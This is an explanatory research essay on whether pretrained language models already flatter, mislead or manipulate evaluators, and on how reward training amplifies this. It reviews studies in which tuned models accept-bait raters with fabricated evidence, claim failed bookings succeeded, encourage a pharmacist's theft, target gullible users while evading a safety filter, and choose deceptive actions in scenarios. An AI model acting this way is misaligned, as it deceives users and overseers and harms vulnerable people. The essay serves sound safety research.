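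The sharpest reply in a forum discussion of *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* was about that last drawback. One commenter thought the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another answered that if rewards can extend sensibly to new situations, so can a notion of normal behavior. The first replied that rewards extend further, because a person can recognize a cure for malaria without recognizing each step toward it as something they might do. I don't see an easy answer to this in the theorem, which doesn't distinguish good unfamiliar steps from bad ones.

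### Caution in other places

Later work moves the pessimism to other parts of the system. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) puts it in the agent's expectations. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses include worlds where the reward falls to a large negative number, −L. After a simple event that has never happened before, the agent can't exclude a short program in which every later reward is −L. The earlier theorem uses the same reasoning, but here it has the opposite effect and makes the agent cautious. When the agent's expected value drops to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over.

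If L is large enough, the optimizing part of the agent never triggers a given simple event before a mentor has. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L required, and the agent treats good novelty the same as bad. The agent is not computable and has not been tested experimentally, and Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor without the same restraint. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also has an agent ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. It proves that, under standard assumptions and if knowledge carries over between similar situations, the agent's performance approaches the best possible while the fraction of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

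*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that developers could run today. It draws an answer from one of several models and tends to keep it only if enough of the others also give it a high probability. Suppose a user trusts that two of three models are safe but doesn't know which two. If one model gives an answer a probability of 10% and the others give it 0.001%, the method keeps that answer about three of every 10,000 times it is drawn. After R failed draws the method returns nothing, and its risk is at most R times the average risk of the two safest models. But even harmless language models may agree on few exact answers, so the method could often return nothing. Agreement also wouldn't help much if models trained on similar text all gave the same simple behavior too much probability.

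*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies the caution to the reward model instead. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but those trained with a pessimistic reward model did better without the penalty, even at a large divergence from the reference. The size of the divergence therefore doesn't reliably show whether a policy is exploiting the reward model.

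*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), by two of the original authors, argues that even advanced imitators of people would probably not cause human extinction, and rejects six arguments to the contrary. This is compatible with their warning about KL budgets. Sampling from an imitator will rarely produce the simple, inhuman behaviors that it makes slightly too likely, whereas training on reward can steer a policy toward them.

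## Whether pretrained models already give evaluator-steering answers

The argument's third premise is that a model of human text rarely or never gives evaluator-steering answers. This is false for agreement with users in most pretrained models that researchers have tested recently. There is less evidence on misleading answers. The best experiments on manipulation, the gravest kind of steering, use tuned models, so the premise remains mostly untested for manipulation by pretrained models.

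### What the training text contains

The web holds plenty of flattery, sales copy, fraud and one-sided argument, but few people have counted any of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) counts state media, using a collection of 118 million articles. State outlets supply up to 17.8% of the web data in some languages with little text online, and the share is highest in Uyghur. This figure doesn't measure propaganda, because state outlets also publish ordinary content such as football scores.

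*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a related problem with Russian-language web text. Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as LGBT rights, so web text about them mostly gives the state's view. The model's developers filtered out some of this text by topic, and knew of no earlier developers who had done so.

Advice is a closer comparison than propaganda, which shows a model how people argue for a fixed conclusion rather than how they please whoever asks. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared chat models' replies to personal questions with top-voted Reddit answers and professional columnists' advice. The models endorsed the user's actions 47% more often on average. The human answers may have been blunter because onlookers and editors chose them, rather than the person asking. Tone may also explain some of the gap. In *Receptiveness,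 Not Sycophancy* (2026), human comments scored higher on common measures of social sycophancy when they were made more receptive without changing their conclusions.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for sycophancy in training data. For each of three open models, they found a direction in the model's internal activations that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing. They then ran samples of training text through the model and scored each by how far its activations lay along that direction. Pretraining text scored lowest for all three models. Almost none of it reached the top 2.5% of scores, compared with 3–6% of instruction-tuning conversations.

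That comparison is less reliable than it looks. Only the conversations have a chat format, and subtracting one common average from every score, as the team did, cannot remove the effect of that difference. The top-scoring datasets were also full of words like "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly track warmth. Finally, flattery too rare to show up in a few thousand samples can still amount to a lot of text. If it made up one part in 5,000 of a trillion-token corpus, the model would be trained on 200 million tokens of it.

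Some evaluator-steering tactics are missing or rare in human text. Nobody could have written tactics to exploit a particular reward model's errors before that model existed, although padding and false confidence may exploit those errors by chance. Plans to manipulate a specific person are probably scarce too, because a con artist's letters to a victim seldom reach the public web.

### The dispute over agreement

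In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues reported that pretrained models already tend to agree with users. In one of their prompts, the user is Alice, a language researcher who thinks recent work in her field has gone well, and the model must say whether most of that work is on the wrong track. Larger models agreed with the user much more often, and reinforcement learning from human feedback made little difference. They found this worrying but perhaps to be expected, since many people on discussion sites talk to others with similar views.

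The blogger nostalgebraist found the result startling. A pretrained model has little basis for confidently predicting that the "Assistant" in an unfamiliar transcript will agree with the user, so such strong agreement would be an odd failure of calibration. In *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models. Models of every size agreed with the user only slightly more than half the time. A commenter who worked at OpenAI reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Two later tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

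The discussion ruled out several explanations. One original author suspected a difference in counting, but counting the original way gave very similar results. Restoring the exact end of the original prompt moved one model from 53.7% to 56.7% and another from 53.5% to 52.6%. Someone else wondered whether Anthropic's supposedly untuned model had first been trained to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez said it had not. Differences in the training text remained a plausible explanation, but outsiders could not compare the two companies' data.

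Newer base models look more like Anthropic's. Yang and colleagues ran the Perez tests on three open models. The base versions all sided with the user 71–72% of the time, where 50% is neutral, and the final versions did so 92–94% of the time. By the formula for the smallest divergence, going from 72% to 93% requires only 0.14 nats, so only an extremely tight KL budget would prevent it.

Some of this agreement may be little more than repetition of an answer mentioned in the prompt. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before multiple-choice questions that the model otherwise answered correctly, and measured how far the claim shifted the odds toward B. In every base model, a professor's claim shifted the odds more than that of a stranger who is usually wrong. But just mentioning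 that B was one of the options had between half and all of the professor's effect. In base models, the user's own opinion added about one logit to the effect of a mention, which multiplies the odds of B by about 2.7.

### Yielding across 741 checkpoints

Huang and Cai (2026) provide the fullest evidence in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested 741 checkpoints (saved copies of models at different points in training), 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints came from 30 lineages, each running from a model's early pretraining to its release.

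Each trial began with a short moral scenario, such as one about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in another. The user then stated an opinion, issued a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?", or said something neutral, and the model gave a second verdict. They measured capitulation as how much more often the verdict flipped after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark.

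At the end of OLMo-3 7B's first pretraining stage, the model abandoned the planted verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark alone. Without such a control, researchers can mistake instability for deference. Yang and colleagues report that base models abandoned between 59% and 78% of their correct answers under repeated pushback, but their test had no neutral condition, so some of those models might have changed their answers anyway.

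Even after subtracting flips of this kind, Huang and Cai found that yielding came before post-training (instruction tuning and everything after it) in most lineages. They saw several different histories:

- K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first available checkpoint, and showed no lasting trend over 53 checkpoints.
- Apertus v1 8B yielded little during pretraining. Its capitulation score was 0.10 at the base stage, 0.27 after instruction tuning and 0.30 at release.
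- OLMo-3 7B went from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training, a late stage in which the model still predicts text but from a more selective mix. The jump came when that mix began to include instruction data.

Post-training then raised capitulation in some models and lowered it in others. From the OLMo-3 7B base, for example, one route to a released model lowered it and another raised it. Across 29 lineages, capitulation typically changed by 0.11 between base and release.

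In six released models that share a base with others, the base model's pattern of yielding added little to predictions of which questions the released model would yield on. Huang and Cai predicted how strongly each question would make the released model yield to a stated opinion. They first accounted for how an earlier checkpoint answered without pressure, then added that checkpoint's own pattern of yielding. This removed at most 15% of the remaining error when the checkpoint was the base model, but 85–98% when it was the released model's own preference-tuned checkpoint. Using a model built from the same base by another route removed at most 44%. On the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a flip from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own instruction-tuned model, although both started from Llama-3.1 8B.

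A tester can learn from a base model roughly whether yielding is common, but not which users will get a yielding answer after tuning. This does not refute the second premise, because pure selection could also rearrange the pattern if the reward for yielding differed from question to question. The pattern survived better in five OLMo-3 7B models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, without instruction tuning. For these models, predicting from the base removed 33–94% of the error.

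Yao and colleagues reached a different conclusion about bare challenges. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models they could test mostly kept a correct answer. Every tuned version gave it up more often than its base, even when the two had been equally confident. The results may conflict because these models had chosen their own answers, while Huang and Cai planted answers the models might not have given. The two studies also used different questions and mostly different models. Yao and colleagues think much of the wider disagreement comes from treating deference to a claim in the prompt as the same behavior as giving up an answer in conversation. That can't explain the dispute between Perez and nostalgebraist, because both tested agreement with a view in the prompt.

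### Text written by and about AI

The OLMo-3 result complicates the phrase "a model of human text". The base model counts as pretrained because it has only predicted text, but some of that text was instructions and replies to them. Huang and Cai caution that they cannot isolate the cause of the jump because data, objectives and training time change together. The jump also appeared when they marked the speakers with plain labels. With the chat template, the early checkpoints failed a basic comprehension check.

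AI systems write much of this material. Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models that had themselves been preference-tuned generated a sizable part of the instruction data for the models in their study. A habit that one company's raters rewarded can therefore reach another company's model as ordinary training text.

Writing about AI could also matter, because science fiction and AI safety research describe machines that plan to fool a known evaluator, while human letters may contain few such plans. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test the effect of such writing. Their filter for text about AI or hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000 flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. In other runs, they left the ordinary data unchanged and added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI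 systems behaved either badly or well.

They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The topics included deception, sycophancy and seeking power. In one scenario, the assistant can make its successor loyal to the assistant's values but appear obedient to evaluators. The table gives the share of bad choices.

| Training text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
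|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The unfiltered model chose badly 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choice, so it may have had only a weak preference. The fall to 22–31% after filtering is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes such choices more likely. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI kept its advantage after identical instruction and preference tuning. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, it chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

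Picking a described action from two options is very different from steering an evaluator in conversation. But the experiment shows that a pretrained model's base rate depends partly on what its developers include in the training data, so the third premise could hold for one base model but not for another of the same size.

### Misleading a listener

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) compared deception in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1. The model played a nutritionist, a charity fundraiser, a seller inviting a buyer to view a house, or one side in a negotiation over items. It had a goal but no instruction to deceive. A second model played the listener.

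Their preferred measure, belief misalignment, uses a language model to estimate the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, and compares them with the facts. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the listener was more misled. Of the five measures they tried, this one correlated best with human ratings of deceptiveness, at 0.79.

| Task | 8B base | 8B tuned | 70B base | 70B tuned |
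|---|---|---|---|---|
| House viewing | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Charity appeal | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Negotiation | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

(The paper's discussion also gives 0.52 for the larger tuned model in the house task, but the 235% increase it reports matches 0.67.)

Tuning reduced the misleading effect in both advice and charity conversations and increased it in both house conversations. In the charity task, the base models misled listeners more than their tuned versions did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretrained models almost never leave people with false beliefs.

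It is less clear that the base models' misleading statements would have earned approval. A base model may get the features of a house wrong because it loses track of the prompt, and an evaluator would usually rate such a muddled answer poorly. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the larger base model scored low on the house task because it could not fully engage in the strategy. A belief misalignment score measures how far listeners ended up from the truth, so 0.60 doesn't mean that 60% of the replies were deceptive, and the score can't be used directly as a base rate in the formulas for a KL budget.

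None of these experiments directly tested whether base models already produce convincing errors. A direct test would be to sample a base model's wrong answers and count how many a hurried rater accepts.

### Manipulation tests on tuned models

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which is a tuned model, or read cards arguing for one side. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal and, in one condition, told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the other condition, they told it not to deceive or invent facts.

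In the policy conversations, an automated judge found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies when the model had been told to use them, and in 8.8% when it had been given only the hidden goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views or got them to act. Across the experiments, the frequency of manipulative cues did not reliably predict success. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to test the third premise, which concerns whether answers influence the evaluator. The 8.8% also comes from a tuned model with an assigned goal, so it is weak evidence of how a pretrained model would answer an ordinary question.

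A single rate would not be enough to describe even one model, because how much a model manipulates can vary by task. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six frontier models in 13,590 scenarios, including bargaining, debate and sales. They ranked the models from most to least manipulative in each of five settings, and the average correlation between rankings was only 0.055. For example, the most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales.

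Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, scored 13 tuned models on 15 manipulation strategies in conversations with simulated users. Flattering feedback was among the most common. Flat denial of facts never appeared in 13,000 conversations. They think this is probably because conventional tuning penalizes it heavily. If so, its absence isn't evidence about pretrained models, which learned from internet text where people often deny plain facts. Results from tuned models can therefore understate a pretrained model's bad behavior as well as exaggerate it.

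### Whether human examples limit persuasion

If pretrained models contain some manipulation, it might be no better than what people produce, because people wrote the examples. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of this so far. In 18,978 text conversations, tuned models and human persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy or get them to donate to charity.

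The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems beat them by another 4.6 points. After two sessions with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, the debaters still lost by 4.1 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI average by more than chance would explain.

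The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and the number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

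If human examples set a limit, it applies at most to what a model can do in a message of a given length, and a tie with one group of experts under one set of instructions doesn't prove that even this limit exists. Over a whole conversation, the model had a larger effect than any human in the study because it could use so many familiar human techniques so quickly. The third premise therefore can't rest on the idea that a model's answers will be weak because people are weak persuaders.

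These models were told to persuade, and much of what they did was give reasons rather than manipulate. But the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think that the partner had lied. A rater who doesn't check facts could likewise reward a long, confident answer. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months, but this fading would not help in preference tuning, where the rater scores the answer straight away.

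## What training on approval has brought out

Training on approval has produced all three grades of evaluator steering. A chat product began agreeing with nearly anything its users told it, paid evaluators found wrong answers harder to catch, and a model learned to manipulate simulated users who were easy to sway. In each case, the starting model probably already gave milder or clumsier versions of the answers that training made common. But none of the main accounts reports a measured KL divergence, so we can't tell from them how small a KL budget would have prevented the result.

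### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the clearest case from a real product, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, covering correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

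This explanation fits the argument's second premise. A signal can suppress sycophancy only if the model would otherwise show some, so the update may have removed a restraint on an existing habit.

A modest change in the mix of rewards could sharply increase flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the main signal and two points higher on user approval, and the total reward is a weighted average of the two. With weights of 80% and 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher. If the reference model flatters in 20% of its answers and β is 0.1, the formula for the best policy gives 0.5% flattery under the first mix and 65% under the second.

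Neither this account nor OpenAI's shorter, earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives a rate of flattery before or after the update, a KL figure or the length of training. In the earlier account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The episode is therefore compatible with selection, but the update might also have taught the model kinds of flattery that earlier versions would almost never have produced.

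The checks before release were unlikely to catch the problem. None of them measured sycophancy. A small user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in training, so a bias toward agreement would have improved the trial results too. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favorable ratings and launched it.

### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

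*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference tuning makes errors harder for human evaluators to catch.

In the first task, a model answered questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. It chose one of two answers and argued for its choice. The starting model was the pretrained Llama-2 7B, fine-tuned on 531 examples of such arguments. In the second task, a model wrote programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. The starting model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, fine-tuned on 2,148 correct solutions.

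For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments in the same task, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This rule imitated the evaluators, who wrote two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study. Its results had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between the verdicts of different humans.

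The team then tuned the models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports the KL penalty or the final divergence. Afterward, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know which model had written each answer.

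| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before tuning | Wrong answers accepted after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely improved. The acceptance rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so changes in accuracy don't distort the comparison. The evaluators used the full three minutes for arguments from both models and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

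The acceptance rates before tuning are nearly a direct test of whether a model already makes convincing errors. Evaluators accepted between 30% and 47% of the starting models' wrong answers, so errors that evaluators would accept were common before any training on approval. Some of this was probably guessing, since an evaluator who knew nothing would accept about half of the wrong answers in the reading task. But guessing can't explain the 65–70% accepted after tuning. The starting models had already been trained on examples, so the rate for a purely pretrained model is unknown.

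The formula for the smallest divergence gives only about 0.12 nats for a rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, and less for the other two rises. Almost any KL budget that allowed useful tuning would also allow changes of this size.

The learned tactics in the reading task look mostly like selection. Both the starting model and the tuned model invented evidence, but the starting model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, the tuned model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. The starting model also tended to contradict itself, for example by defending one option and ending with the other. The tuned model argued for one option throughout, and any false causal steps in its reasoning were harder to spot.

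The programming results are harder to classify. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed an evaluator's first test, while the tuned model's could pass all three to five tests that the evaluator wrote. For one problem, the tuned model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the starting model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's. Tuned programs were also less readable, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, and they avoided the kind of line that evaluators often checked for crashes. The starting model may have written some programs like these, since evaluators accepted 29.6% of its wrong programs, but Wen and colleagues did not count how often each tactic occurred before tuning.

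Models trained with a reward for actual correctness became more accurate, and acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the increase under the flawed rewards came from what those rewards favored, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### When the honest answer is out of reach

The reading experiment had a further problem, which the paper did not mention. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each story off after 482 tokens. In 86–88% of the examples, GPT-4o judged that the shortened story did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given no story at all, so they could score how an argument sounded but couldn't check it against the text.

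In these conditions, the policy could rarely earn its reward by answering correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original experiment, the tuned models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting model that Wen's team published already answered B in 88.5% of cases. Training therefore strengthened a tendency that was useless for the task, and the policy could raise its score mainly by making better arguments.

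Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened stories therefore explain much of the original failure to improve, but the original drop in accuracy must also have depended on the older model or the prompts.

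This is a serious objection to the size of the reported effects in the reading task, but it is less decisive about whether tuning makes errors more convincing. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Even if a model answers 72% of questions correctly, people might accept more of its wrong answers than before. For programming, they found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, but they did not rerun the experiment. These limits could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

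Wen's team replied that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source. That is a reasonable model of some evaluation, but it doesn't justify withholding most of the story from the policy.

Both sets of results are consistent with the argument about selection. By the covariance rule, tuning amplifies whatever varies together with reward. In the original experiment, persuasiveness could affect the reward, but correctness hardly could. Once the reward model was given the story, correct answers had an advantage and became more common. Wen's figures are therefore poor estimates of what well-run preference tuning does today, but they may be a fair warning about tasks that evaluators can't check.

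### Learning to encourage simulated users

The strongest evidence that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. (Carroll also worked on the critique of Wen's experiment.) Their main starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training. They placed it in four kinds of conversation:

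- A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as gambling, theft or violence.
- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error.
- A user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
- A user asks a political question that hints at the answer they want.

The training method was an iterated form of Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO). KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down data without needing pairs of answers to the same prompt. Each round had four steps.

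1. The current model talks to thousands of simulated users, once for each starting situation.
2. A second language model takes the user's perspective and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest drop out.
4. One pass of KTO makes replies like the good ones more likely, relative to a reference model, and replies like the bad ones less likely. The resulting model starts the next round.

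The coefficient β, which has a similar role here to the penalty coefficient, was 0.1. Training continued until the ratings stopped rising. The published algorithm does not specify whether the reference in step 4 stays at the original model or moves to the newest one. If it moved, the penalty would have limited the total change much less. The main text does not report a measured KL divergence.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and told her how to do it unnoticed. In the booking conversations, the model learned to claim failed bookings had succeeded. When users asked about trying something harmful, it left out the negative consequences, and on political questions it came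 to agree strongly even with extreme views.

Williams and colleagues plot how often these behaviors occurred before and after training but don't give the numbers in the text. They describe the starting model as almost entirely unproblematic, except for some of the advice about trying something new. Its agreement on political questions was also high from the start. The same behaviors emerged in Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

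Training found better-rated replies only by random sampling, without searching for manipulative ones, so the first replies it rewarded must have been ones that the safety-trained model already gave. An earlier version of the experiment, which only trained the model to imitate the best-rated conversations, was even closer to pure selection. It led to similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

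Repeated selection can still reach very rare behavior. If a model perfectly imitates the best-rated sixteenth of its conversations, any behavior can become at most 16 times as frequent as before. After five rounds, the limit is 16^5, or about a million times as frequent. A one-in-a-million reply would almost certainly not appear among the few thousand conversations of the first round, but milder replies of the same kind might. If rewarding those also makes the extreme reply more likely, it can appear in later rounds and be rewarded directly.

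So the results don't show that the starting model would have praised the pharmacist's plan even once in 10,000 attempts. Testing this would require sampling that model many times on the same prompts, as Wu and colleagues did for mathematics questions, and Williams and colleagues don't report doing so.

### Two users in a hundred

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful validation. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into two groups. One group was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and rated harmful encouragement highly, while the other was independent and did not. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot might keep in its memory.

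Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. The susceptible users got about as much harmful advice as when they were a larger share. A forum post also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* suggests that the number of susceptible users in the training data matters more than their share. In a round with 4,000 conversations, 2% is still 80. A policy that changes only for those users can also keep its average KL divergence small.

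The model learned to target susceptible users even when the notes did not describe them as gullible. In one variation, half of all users were susceptible and liked red, while the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target susceptible users when the notes described character. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful. In another variation, both groups started with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only as the conversation went on. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

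In the color experiment, human text presumably contained no rule that people who like red want encouragement to steal. The starting model may have given encouraging replies at some low rate to every user, but the link to red came from the feedback. This is consistent with selection on each prompt separately. It also means that even a perfect record of the starting model's behavior would not have revealed which users the trained model would manipulate. Huang and Cai's results on yielding also support this conclusion.

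Standard tests missed the change. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on a toxicity benchmark and on two sycophancy benchmarks from Sharma and colleagues (2023), whose work had already given some evidence that preference tuning contributes to sycophancy. The therapy model with 2% susceptible users showed no difference from the original.

Adding ordinary safety data to the training made the tests more misleading. It improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful therapy advice, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training examples. A reader of the forum post asked what would happen if the tests included the notes about a susceptible user. The team expected much worse scores, since the notes triggered the behavior.

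### Answers that no one rewarded

Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to screen each conversation before training and removed those it classified as harmful. This often reduced the harmful behavior but did not eliminate it, for two reasons.

In the booking conversations, the filter caught the lies but missed subtler steering. The trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter let many of these replies through, even though its input included the tool's error and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. Filtering therefore changed which form of steering earned approval, and training selected for that form.

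In the therapy conversations, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the model learned to give them anyway. By the end of training, the filter was rejecting nearly all of the model's conversations. The team's explanation is that, among the replies that passed, slightly more encouraging ones got higher ratings, and the model extended this trend to replies far more extreme than any it had trained on.

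A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a therapist model gives five kinds of reply to a user who wants to steal, ordered from least to most encouraging, and the filter removes the last two. Users prefer more encouraging replies, so training multiplies the odds of a reply by 20 for each step toward encouragement.

| Reply | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Warns against stealing | 90% | 3% |
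| Expresses sympathy and warns mildly | 9% | 6% |
| Calls the urge understandable | 0.9% | 12% |
| Encourages the theft (filtered out) | 0.09% | 24% |
| Encourages it and helps plan it (filtered out) | 0.01% | 54% |

Because training raised encouragement in general, the two harmful kinds of reply make up nearly 79% of replies, although no one rewarded any of them. If training had raised only the kinds of reply that passed the filter, the harmful kinds would have fallen to about 0.02%. The KL divergence is about 6.2 nats, less than half that of the final summarization models in the earlier table.

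The second premise still holds literally, but the example makes it much less reassuring. In a network with shared parameters, approval of mild answers during training can make harsh ones common too, whereas a developer who relied on selection might expect only answers the evaluator approved to become common.

The real experiment doesn't prove that this happened. The filter made mistakes, so some harmful replies may have reached the training data and been rewarded directly. But the replies that passed were much less harmful than the model's average output, so such leakage is less likely to be the whole explanation.

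Other results suggest that training affected more than the rewarded replies. A model trained only on conversations about trying something harmful consistently lied about failed bookings. When the researchers asked a trained therapy model to write private reasoning before it answered, the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. According to the notes for one user, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him painfully, but the model concluded that the doctors were wrong. Training had never included private reasoning, so these justifications had not been rewarded.

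In rare cases the reasoning described openly manipulative aims, but this may not be evidence of intent. The researchers had used an extreme prompt that told the model to keep questioning its own motives, and they caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

### The objection that the users were simulated

All the feedback in these experiments came from simulated users. In three of the four settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated the user, so the main policy trained against a copy of the model it had started from. It could have learned behavior that gets good feedback from that model but would not get it from people. The Gemma-2 results make it less likely that the findings depend on the policy and the simulated user starting as the same model, but the Gemma-2 models also trained against simulated users.

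Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings were also unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, so no honest reply could give users what they wanted, much as the shortened stories kept Wen's model from answering correctly. In the conversations about trying something harmful, users who went ahead always had a good experience, which raised their ratings. GPT-4o-mini also rated most of the replies for harmfulness, so both the reward and the measurement depended on language models.

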